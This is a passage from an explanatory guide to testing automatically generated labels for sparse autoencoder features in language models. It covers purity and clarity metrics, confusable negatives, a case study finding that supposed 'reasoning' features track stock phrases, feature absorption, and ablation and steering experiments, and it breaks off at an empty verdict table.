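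Purity uses the same ratings, but measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept. It is the average precision across the possible thresholds, which removes the need to choose one. Each text without the concept lowers the score if it ranks above any text with it.

One of their examples is a feature labeled "belt" that fires on the expression "under someone's belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, presumably because few of the sampled texts mention belts that hold up trousers. Its clarity is low because a model asked for texts about belts mostly writes about that kind, and the feature doesn't fire on those texts. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so its clarity and purity are lower.

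Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. Labels from the researchers' own explainer averaged 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69. In a dictionary with four times as many features, the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell to 0.29, while responsiveness fell by only 0.03 and purity by 0.04. The researchers suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

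None of these three measures uses confusable negatives. Suppose a feature labelled "coffee" fires on the letters "coff". Texts about coffee contain those letters and random texts rarely do, so clarity will be high. Purity will fall only if the 500 include texts about coffins.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A bad score can have at least four causes, which need different corrections. To tell them apart, the tester has to read the texts on which the feature or the judge went wrong.

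If the label is too broad, the judge marks close negatives as matches because they do fit the label, as with "belt". The feature may still not fire on any of the confusable negatives. A narrower label should then lower the judge's false-positive rate and still fit every context where the feature fires.

A feature with several meanings also fires on texts without the labeled concept, and those texts fall into one or more coherent groups. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a feature as a list of concepts joined by "or", so a label that names only one of them is too narrow. Adding the missing meaning to the label may fix it. If the extra texts have nothing in common, as with the many unrelated words in the "each" example, no short label will describe the feature.

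When a feature tracks a cue, its unexpected firings share that cue. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, stress-tested public SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 and found several cases. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin", and one labelled as being about Morocco fires on "morsel" and "morals". A third, labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires just as readily on the exposure of a photograph. This last case could also count as a feature with two meanings, and more negatives would help to decide. If the feature also fires on "exposure" in finance and mountaineering, the simplest explanation is that it tracks the word.

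Judges also make mistakes. Puri and colleagues tested cheaper judges by comparing their ratings with those of GPT-4o, which had found the concept absent in 243,233 texts and clearly present in 19,716. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93.4% of the first group and 79.3% of the second. It therefore disagreed on about 16,000 texts in the first group, almost as many as GPT-4o rated clearly present. FADE discards those that GPT-4o mini rated "partly present", but any that it rated "clearly present" would lower a feature's purity even if nothing were wrong with the feature. A person can reread a sample of the texts on which the judge's rating and the feature's activation disagree. If the person finds that the judge misapplied the label, the label itself may be fine.

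### What a pass leaves open

A label can be accurate and still fit many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyses 722 features from two models, using labels that people wrote by hand for the *Sparse Feature Circuits* project. The features have only 235 distinct labels, and 82% share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", describes 101 features across 18 layers.

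McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have label $a$, the uncertainty that remains after reading the label is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 2.85\ \text{bits}$$

which corresponds to a choice between about seven equally likely features. Without the label it would be 9.5 bits.

The exact figures need some caution. McCann gives counts of 470 and 277 features for the two models, with one duplicate, which would make 746 rather than 722. Many of the features also come from the same small area of grammar, so they are more likely to share a label than features picked at random. When features in different layers share a label, the model may be carrying one concept through several layers, which McCann accepts as a harmless collision.

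Other shared labels hide real differences. The people who labelled the "plural nouns" features noted that some fire in algebra and others in scientific text or in several languages. A set of confusable negatives made of singular nouns would not reveal this, because all of these features might pass. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a feature $f$, the tester finds the $k$ features that most often fire on the same texts. For each such neighbour $g$, the tester takes pairs of texts, where $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge $J$ sees only the label of $f$ and rates how likely each text is to activate the feature:

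$$S_{\text{disc}}=\frac1k\sum_{g}P\big(J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big)$$

A score near 1 means the label separates $f$ from its neighbours. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature, because both texts fit it. Features that always fire together provide no such pairs of texts, and no input-oriented label could separate them. McCann defined the score and gave a procedure but did not run it with a judge, so there are no results for real labels yet.

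Ronge and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale, without a judge. One layer of Llama 3.1 has five features with labels about coffee, among them "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". For each label they picked ten terms that should suit it best, such as "WiFi" for cafés and "Pinot Noir" for drinks, and compared the five features' rescaled activations. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five groups of terms, compared with an average of one for random matching.

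The test used fifty terms with no surrounding text, so it is weak evidence about features in general. The missing context also makes the test understate how well the drinks feature detects drinks, since it fires on "coffee" after "cup of" but not on "coffee" alone. Its label is still wrong, because the feature also fires in "cup of poison". The labels would be little help to anyone choosing between these five features.

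A pass also doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. McCann cites two comparisons with random baselines. *Automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained and random transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found similar interpretability scores for autoencoders trained on real models and on models with random weights. *Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) reported that random baselines match trained autoencoders on such scores. This may be because even an untrained network processes different words differently, so some of its features will fire on a single word. If a feature fires only on "stop", the label "the word stop" would be correct and could pass every test on confusable and close negatives.

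Running features from an untrained copy of the model through the same procedure, with the same explainer, judge and kinds of negatives, gives a baseline for the pass rate. If 70% of the labels pass for the trained model and 65% for the untrained one, most of the passes are weak evidence about what training added, although each label may still describe its own feature correctly.

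## A worked case: do features selected for "reasoning" track reasoning?

Researchers often look for features behind a complex behaviour by comparing text that shows the behaviour with text that doesn't. They may then label a feature "reasoning" because it is much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang, Chen and Sojoudi (2026) check such features in two stages. They first insert words that strongly activate a feature into ordinary text, then have a language model write counterexamples. None of the 248 features that went through the second stage passed.

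### Choosing the candidates

The team studied six open-weight models: two sizes of Gemma 3, two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only dedicated reasoning model among them. The reasoning text came from two datasets of step-by-step solutions. One contains 1,000 hard maths problems, and the other contains about 6,000 questions on subjects ranging from logic puzzles to everyday decisions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of books, academic writing and web pages. In total, the team studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

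For each configuration, the team took 1,000 texts of each kind, cut them to at most 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar a$ is a feature's average over the texts of one kind, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the two groups. Features also needed a $d$ of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a statistically significant difference. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates, although one configuration had only 78.

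By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the activations followed two bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 0.8 would mean that a random reasoning text activates the feature more than a random ordinary text 71% of the time. For 0.5 the figure is 64%, and for 0.2 it is 56%. In Llama 3.1 and the Gemma 2 models, the candidates' average $d$ was between 0.60 and 1.02. The candidates distinguish the two kinds of text, but their activations on the two overlap a lot.

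The features that ranked highest depended heavily on the choice of dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. Features that respond to reasoning in general should have ranked high on both.

### Inserting a feature's tokens into ordinary text

A deletion test checks whether a feature needs certain words to activate. Token injection adds those words to other text to see whether they are enough to activate the feature.

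For each feature, the team listed the tokens with the highest average activation and the token pairs and triples that activated it most. They then inserted a few of these into ordinary 64-token passages. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting whole pairs to keep each token next to its usual neighbour. For each method, they compared 500 edited passages with 500 unedited ones and calculated $d$ again, this time for the shift the inserted tokens caused.

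The team classified each feature by the largest of its eight shifts. A feature counted as token-driven if that shift had a $d$ of at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5. The team called the rest context-dependent.

Across the 22 configurations, they report that 45% to 90% of the candidates were token-driven to at least a weak degree. (A few of the detailed results fall slightly outside this range.) The share with a large effect is smaller. It was 23% to 66% in the main results, which cover Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model. The other three models show how much the two counts can differ:

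| Model and dataset | Large effect | Medium | Small | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, maths | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, general | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B, general | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

In the Gemma 2 models, most of the features that reacted to the tokens reacted only weakly. For those features, the result shows that the tokens contribute to the activation, but not that they explain most of it.

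A large effect is good evidence against the label "reasoning". In the one configuration where the team compared the eight methods, placing the tokens at the start of the passage worked best for about 70% of features. Those tokens have none of the passage before them, so a feature that fires on them needs almost no context.

The team also compared activation levels for one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model:

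| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

They conclude that the inserted tokens raise activation to the level of reasoning text. The tokens close 94% of the gap between the means, but only 36% of the gap between the medians. A few very large values probably dominate the mean. Much of the typical difference therefore comes from something the three tokens don't supply, which could be longer phrases, more cue words, or reasoning.

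### Searching for counterexamples

The second stage tested the context-dependent features in each configuration, or a random sample of 20 if there were more. For each feature, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what activates it and then wrote two kinds of text. False positives were texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature. False negatives were paraphrases of reasoning texts that strongly activate the feature, and were meant to keep the reasoning without activating it.

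The team ran every text through the model under test. A candidate false positive succeeded if the feature's peak activation on it was more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a candidate false negative succeeded if the peak was below one twentieth of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, and the search ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then wrote a final interpretation and classified the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or a confound, which responds to something that merely accompanies reasoning.

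Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine. Feature 4010 in the smaller Gemma 3 model is typical. It fires on a solution to a problem about Lily's stamps: "Then, I need to subtract the number of stamps she lost, which is 1." Gemini's false positive begins "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." Gemini's interpretation is that the feature fires as strongly on such chores as on planning a solution. The false negative solves the stamp problem without the first-person plan, using sentences such as "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step", and the feature barely fires.

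This pair is good evidence that the label "reasoning" is wrong for this feature. The evidence for Gemini's replacement label is weaker. That label describes a detector for the phrase "First, I need to" that fires on "I", but the activation on "I" can't depend on "need to", because those words come later. If the feature really fires there, "'I' after 'First,'" would be a better label, and a tester could check it by deleting "First,". Gemini's explanation of another feature has the same problem, because that feature supposedly fires on a comma due to the "I need to" that comes after it.

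A feature classed as "context-dependent" here may still respond to simple wording. Feature 4010 passed the injection test, yet it seems to respond to a short stock phrase. Most of the other confounds are similar. They include formal academic wording, openings like "Let's break down", and markers of sequence. One feature responds to words such as "separately" and "individually" and also fires on a text about packing plates.

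### Why sparsity could favour the cue

The team gives a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might preserve the style of reasoning text and lose its content. They model an activation vector as the sum of two parts. One part is a cue, such as a stock phrase, which always has about the same strength $a$ and lies along a single direction. The other part is the content, which varies from text to text and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with average total energy (the sum of its squared values) $b^2$.

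The autoencoder in this analysis minimises the same kind of loss as that of Cunningham and colleagues, in which $\alpha$ sets the penalty on activations. If all its directions are at right angles to each other, the best solution is simple. It shrinks every value by $\alpha/2$ and sets any value smaller than that to zero. A strong cue loses only a little, while content that is thinly spread can disappear almost entirely. The team proves that

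$$\text{share of the content's energy that survives}\;\le\;\frac{2\,\varphi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\alpha\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. As $k$ grows, so does $u$, and the bound quickly approaches zero.

Suppose $a=b=1$, so that cue and content have equal energy, and $\alpha=0.2$. With 1,000 content directions, a typical content value is about 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.1, and less than 0.2% of the content's energy remains. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its energy. With only ten content directions, a typical content value is about 0.32, and roughly 59% of the content's energy remains. The team proves a similar bound for autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest activations.

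The analysis makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the autoencoder's feature directions are all at right angles, which is impossible in most real autoencoders because they have many more features than the activation vector has entries. The second is that the content follows a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, and the result depends mostly on this. If each text used only five of the 1,000 content directions, with a different five each time, the same energy would give values of about 0.45, and about 60% would then survive the same penalty. This case may be closer to reality, since researchers use sparse autoencoders because they expect a text to involve only a few of the available concepts. The theorem shows how an autoencoder could favour a cue, but the experiments are needed to tell whether these autoencoders did.

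### Testing the conclusion

Noise is a minor problem here, even though only the strongest of eight injection effects is counted. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06 when the tokens have no effect, so the chance that the best of eight methods reaches 0.2 by luck is below 1%.

A more serious problem is that the edited text is compared with unedited text. Three stray words at the start of a passage make it unusual, which might raise some activations whatever the words are. The team lists no control that inserts other tokens, such as the top tokens of an unrelated feature. This matters most for the weak effects, which could disappear if the control tokens also shifted the activation by a $d$ of 0.15.

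The counterexample search shows that counterexamples exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Gemini gets up to 50 attempts of each kind over ten rounds, and needs only three successes. For 75% of the 153 features for which the team reports the number of rounds, it finished within two, so at least three of at most ten texts of each kind had worked. Gemini found these counterexamples easily, but it wrote the texts for that purpose. A feature that fires on 80% of reasoning texts and 1% of ordinary ones could also fail this test. Measuring those two rates would require a fixed set of texts that nobody had adapted to the feature.

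Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One false positive is a plan for answering a question about sourdough that works through the biology of fermentation, which many readers would call reasoning. One false negative is a passage weighing the ethical risks of AI, rewritten as a plain statement about where those risks are greatest. The feature may be correct not to activate on that statement. The researchers say they reviewed all the counterexamples by hand but don't report how often independent readers agreed about which texts contain reasoning. Gemini also both wrote the texts and made the final classification, so a misunderstanding of "reasoning" could affect both.

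The definition is also demanding, because a feature counts as genuine only if it keeps tracking reasoning when the words, style and setting change. A feature for borrowing in subtraction would fail, even if the model used it to solve problems. The team acknowledges that the definition may exclude representations that contribute to reasoning indirectly or together with many others. The definition also concerns reasoning visible in a text. A model may do a lot of computation to predict the next word of a text that contains no argument, and a test based on the text alone would count a feature's activity there as an error.

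The study describes no positive control, meaning a feature already known to match its label that went through the same procedure. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the 248 features failed because none of them tracks reasoning or because hardly any feature could pass. A tester could run the search on a feature for French text, with Gemini trying to write English that activates it and French that doesn't. If that feature passed, the failure of the 248 would be much stronger evidence that they don't track reasoning. If it failed too, the thresholds or the search would need to change.

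The team mentions that Gemini's search for confounds was not exhaustive. A limited search can miss counterexamples and so make a feature look better than it is, but every feature failed, so this does little to weaken the result. Their other caution, that different models or autoencoders might give different results, is more important. The Gemma autoencoders have 16,384 features per layer, and the team tested at most 100 of them in each configuration.

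How the team chose those 100 features probably matters even more. The first 64 tokens of a solution often restate the question and state a plan, so a comparison with the Pile will tend to pick out features that respond to such openings. A fairer search for reasoning features might compare sound solutions with confusable negatives in the same style. The study therefore gives strong reason to distrust the label "reasoning" for features found by this kind of comparison, but it can't show that the autoencoders contain no better reasoning features.

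### A small steering experiment

The researchers also steered the larger Gemma 3 model with its three top features for the maths dataset. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, here at twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. They then measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

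| Steered feature | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |

The team describes the changes as minimal, which fits feature 578 but not the other two. For feature 1053, GPQA accuracy fell by 24 points to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Adding so large a vector may simply have disrupted the model, and the team reports no comparison with a random direction of the same size. They treat the experiment as supplementary and point out that simple changes to a model's wording can improve such scores without showing where the reasoning happens.

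Steering can also help. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a gain of 7 percentage points when features are used to redirect models from mistaken lines of reasoning to correct ones. The method chooses features by their effect on the output. It first keeps those that make keywords for a reasoning strategy more likely, which removes over 99% of features, and then ranks the rest by how well they control the strategy. A feature chosen this way could improve a model's answers and still fire on non-reasoning text such as "First, I need to wipe the table".

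## Claims that need other tests: coverage and effect on the output

Suppose a tester runs deletion tests for the label "stop after don't" on 20 contexts where the feature fires, and all 20 happen to contain "don't stop". The label passes these tests and a set of confusable negatives, but it is too narrow because the feature also fires on "won't stop".

A larger sample helps with this mistake. If 5% of the feature's firings are on "won't stop", a random sample of 20 firing contexts has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. The marker finds no "don't" to mark in a "won't stop" context, so the tester learns that the label is incomplete.

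Examples where a feature fires can't reveal cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire. Suppose the same feature doesn't fire on "DON'T STOP" in capitals. Neither a deletion test nor a set of confusable negatives would include such a sentence. A coverage test can find it by collecting instances of the concept and counting how many activate the feature. Testing whether the feature affects what the model writes requires changing the activation inside the model.

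### Measuring coverage without a label

The obvious way to test coverage is to have a language model write texts that fit the label and see whether the feature activates on them, which is roughly how Huang and colleagues measured precision. If the feature activates on only half of these texts, the label may be too broad, or the feature may respond to an arbitrary part of a coherent concept.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids this ambiguity by leaving out the label. For each feature, the researchers collect 15 short passages that activate it and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

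The team tested 2,061 features from a million-feature autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with automated label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most five of their ten new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most two. With so few texts per feature, some of these low scores are due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less, but probably none would score 0.2 or less, so the finding about the 23 is firmer.

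Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared texts with a feature's original passages without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of the genuine passages. This makes poor imitation a less likely explanation, although there were only 24 genuine passages and at least one annotator was also one of the researchers.

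The results mainly describe common features that need little context. The team excluded features that fired in fewer than 15 passages across two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. In the largest autoencoders, these filters removed 79% of the features.

Average sensitivity fell as the autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same decline appeared in seven types of smaller autoencoder. A larger autoencoder can therefore have features that are more precise but less complete in their coverage.

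A tester can compare how often a feature fires on texts modelled on its examples and on texts written from its label. If it fires on nine of ten texts modelled on the examples but only four of ten written from the label, the label is probably too broad. If it fires on four of ten in both sets, the misses are more likely due to the feature than to the label.

### Absorption: when a more specific feature takes over

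One cause of such gaps is feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested. In one of their examples from Gemma 2 2B, a feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and it also carries the information that the word starts with S.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, so their activations add up to 2. A single "short" feature that points halfway between the two directions can produce the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The copy is just as good, and the loss is lower by

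$$\alpha\,(2-\sqrt2)\approx 0.59\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. An autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest activations also gains, because it uses one of its $k$ places instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in an artificial example with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one clean feature for each. The researchers then made the second concept occur only with the first, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The first feature no longer fired when the second concept was present.

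To find out which feature gave Gemma the first letter of "short", the researchers asked the model for that letter and ablated one feature at a time, setting its activation to zero while the model ran. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" part of that feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect largely disappeared. So for this word, the "short" feature supplied the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" feature would normally supply.

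A coverage test on random instances can miss absorption. If "short" makes up 1% of the words that start with S, a feature that fires on all the others but never on "short" still has 99% coverage. A better approach is to test the most common kinds of instance separately, with perhaps 20 texts for each, and to check which other features fire when the tested feature doesn't. Absorption may also explain part of the fall in sensitivity in larger autoencoders, since they contain more specific features, but the sensitivity study did not measure how much.

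### The same sentence in another script

A label such as "Olympic athletes" doesn't specify a language, so a reader may expect the feature to fire on text about athletes in any language the model can process. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this expectation with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing a sentence's words or meaning.

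Karne chose features of Gemma-3-27B that fire on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and kept those whose labels describe content. The table shows how often these features did not fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
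| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Even when a text is only reworded in English, the features fail to fire 7% to 15% of the time. The miss rates for Serbian are higher in every layer, but Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds because the features had to fire on English and Russian to be included, which makes those two languages look better. This does not affect the comparison between the Serbian scripts. The miss rates for Cyrillic and Latin are almost the same in layer 16, but in layer 53 the features miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.48.

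Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that the model saw most in training. That fits the order of the results, but the study doesn't test it directly. A different feature might instead fire on the Serbian text, as in absorption, so the model may still represent the concept.

Two choices in the method make it risky to count every miss against a label. Karne read the activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fires on an athlete's name in the middle counts as inactive. The check on the labels also tested whether they describe content in general, not whether they fit the particular sentence. A better test of a particular label would be to choose sentences that clearly contain the concept and record the highest activation anywhere in each.

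### Three ways to change a feature inside the model

Even a feature that fires on every instance of its concept and on nothing else may have no effect on the output. Later layers may not use its direction, or other features may carry the same information. Researchers test this with three kinds of intervention. If $x$ is the activation vector at a token, $f_i$ the feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction, they replace $x$ with:

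| Intervention | New vector |
|---|---|
| Ablation | $x-f_i\,d_i$ |
| Steering | $x+c\,d_i$ |
| Interchange | $x+(f_i^{\text{source}}-f_i)\,d_i$ |

Ablation removes the feature's contribution to test whether the model's output on this text depends on it. Steering uses a chosen strength $c$, so it can be applied even where the feature is inactive. An interchange intervention sets the feature's activation to its value on a second text, the source. If the feature carries the information that the label describes, the output should change to match the source.

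In the second half of their study, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions on neurons in GPT-2 XL. For example, the model continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They ran this text again but gave a neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now write "2001".

They tested labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, with tasks such as converting units and naming capital cities. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well their labels matched it, then swapped growing shares of the ranked neurons at once. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen because their activations were highest on the relevant words and low on others. They found no task in which changing a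 single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

These results were early evidence against using labels to decide which parts of a model to edit. They don't show that the labels were wrong about the input, because many neurons may together represent a number. In the first layer, 20% of the neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. This should be less of a problem for SAE features, although later studies have found similar mismatches between labels and effects on the output.

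### A feature that predicts failure but does not cause it

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for SAE features that might explain why GPT-2 small fails at a simple task. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The model completed 239 of 300 such prompts correctly, but failed on 42 of the 45 in which John gives "the keys".

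The feature with the strongest link to failure fired almost exclusively on those 45 prompts. Its Neuronpedia label, which scored 96 out of 100, was about cryptographic keys. This suggested that the model fails because it confuses ordinary keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

If that were right, ablating the feature should have improved the answers, but accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The feature predicted failure well, but removing it at this layer did not prevent the failures. The damage may happen in an earlier layer, or other features may carry the same information. When the researchers repeated the analysis with four other random sets of prompts, a different feature had the strongest link to failure each time.

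The label is also doubtful because the feature fires on ordinary keys that one person gives to another. Testing a confusable negative such as "She left the keys on the table" could have revealed this before anyone based an explanation on the label.

### A feature whose effect differs from its label

Ablating one feature, like deleting one of two apologies, can miss an effect because what remains may be enough to produce it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a possible example in Qwen3-1.7B. Subtracting the direction of any one of three features linked to philosophical language left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting all three at the same setting produced text with placeholders, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

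After the researchers subtracted the three features together, a strict search found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts. After they instead added random directions that distorted the activation vector about as much, it found placeholders in only 6 of 2,400. Subtracting other sets of three features produced none in 360 texts, though it often damaged the text in other ways. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the placeholders, and testing each feature separately would have missed the joint effect.

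The study also shows why one steering strength may not be enough to test a label. Another Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If its role were to produce disclaimers, adding its direction should make them more common, or at least leave them as common as before. The researchers asked questions such as "Are you sentient?" and steered with five strengths:

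| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500 the model often wrote about contemplation and introspection instead, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. Much of the change may therefore come from the text breaking down rather than from a second role for the feature.

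The result for Gemma-2-2B-it is cleaner. Subtracting 200 times the direction of a feature with a similar label reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as before, and 89% of the answers were free of heavy repetition. The label describes when this feature fires but doesn't predict the shift to "we".

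However, a feature's activation cannot fall below zero, so at any token where it was below 200, the subtraction pushed the model further than switching the feature off would have. The "we" voice may come from this push in the opposite direction and be weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. How common such switches are is also unclear. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features and found no other coherent case, but Qwen's text was usually already incoherent at the strengths where its style changed.

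### Labels based on the output

If the goal is to predict what a feature does, it makes sense to base its label on its effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. The first uses the matrix $W_U$, with which the model turns its final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. They applied it directly to the feature's direction:

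$$w=W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this step. The explainer then wrote a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in $w$. Computing the scores takes a single matrix multiplication, but it leaves out what later layers do with the feature. The second method includes those layers. The researchers amplified the feature while the model read 32 short texts, then gave the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

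The researchers compared these labels with the usual ones in two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts while amplifying the feature and one for each of two random features. The label passed if a judge could use it to pick out the feature's set.

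The usual labels generally did better on the input test, while the output-based labels generally did better on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both. For example, both kinds are needed to describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also compared the two kinds of label for 100 Gemma features and found 41 pairs similar and 13 unrelated. In the other 46, the output-based label either added a second aspect or described a broader concept.

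The output test is lenient because the label only has to distinguish the feature's output from that of two random features. If a feature makes the model write about dogs, the label "animals" will probably pass. Steering with neighbouring features instead of random ones, such as a feature for cats, would make the test harder for the same reason that confusable negatives do.

FADE, the set of measures by Puri and colleagues, also includes a test of the output, called faithfulness. It changes the feature's activation while the model writes and checks whether the label's concept becomes more common in the text. The comparison with unchanged text is essential because the concept may already be common. If 30% of the model's texts mention food anyway, a rise to 35% is weak support for the label "food".

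### Why a steering effect does not prove the input label

Successful steering cannot replace a deletion test or confusable negatives, because a feature's encoder and decoder can match different concepts. The encoder's weights determine when the feature fires, and the decoder's weights determine what it adds to the activation vector. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based score.

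Suppose amplifying the "don't stop" feature makes the model write pep talks. A judge would match those texts to the label "encouragement to keep going" and pass it, even though the feature also fires on text about buses that don't stop after midnight. Similarly, if steering with a feature improves a model's reasoning, that doesn't show that the feature fires only on reasoning.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a more extreme mismatch in a small artificial model. The model has to represent 32 concepts with eight numbers, so it places some pairs of concepts at opposite ends of the same line. An SAE feature on that line fires for one concept but stays at zero for the other, because its activation cannot be negative. Yet steering backwards along the line produces the second concept. Bal found five such pairs.

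It is unclear how often this happens in language models. In a small check on GPT-2, Bal could match only seven features to known concepts, and one of those did not fire when its concept was present. When this happens, steering can support a label for a concept that never makes the feature fire.

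## Reaching a verdict and revising the label

Steering can't show whether an input label is right, so the verdict depends on the deletion test and the confusable negatives. A label can pass or fail each test, and the four combinations point to different problems.

| Deletion test | Confusable negatives | Likeliest diagnosis | Rival diagnosis | Next test | Wording the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
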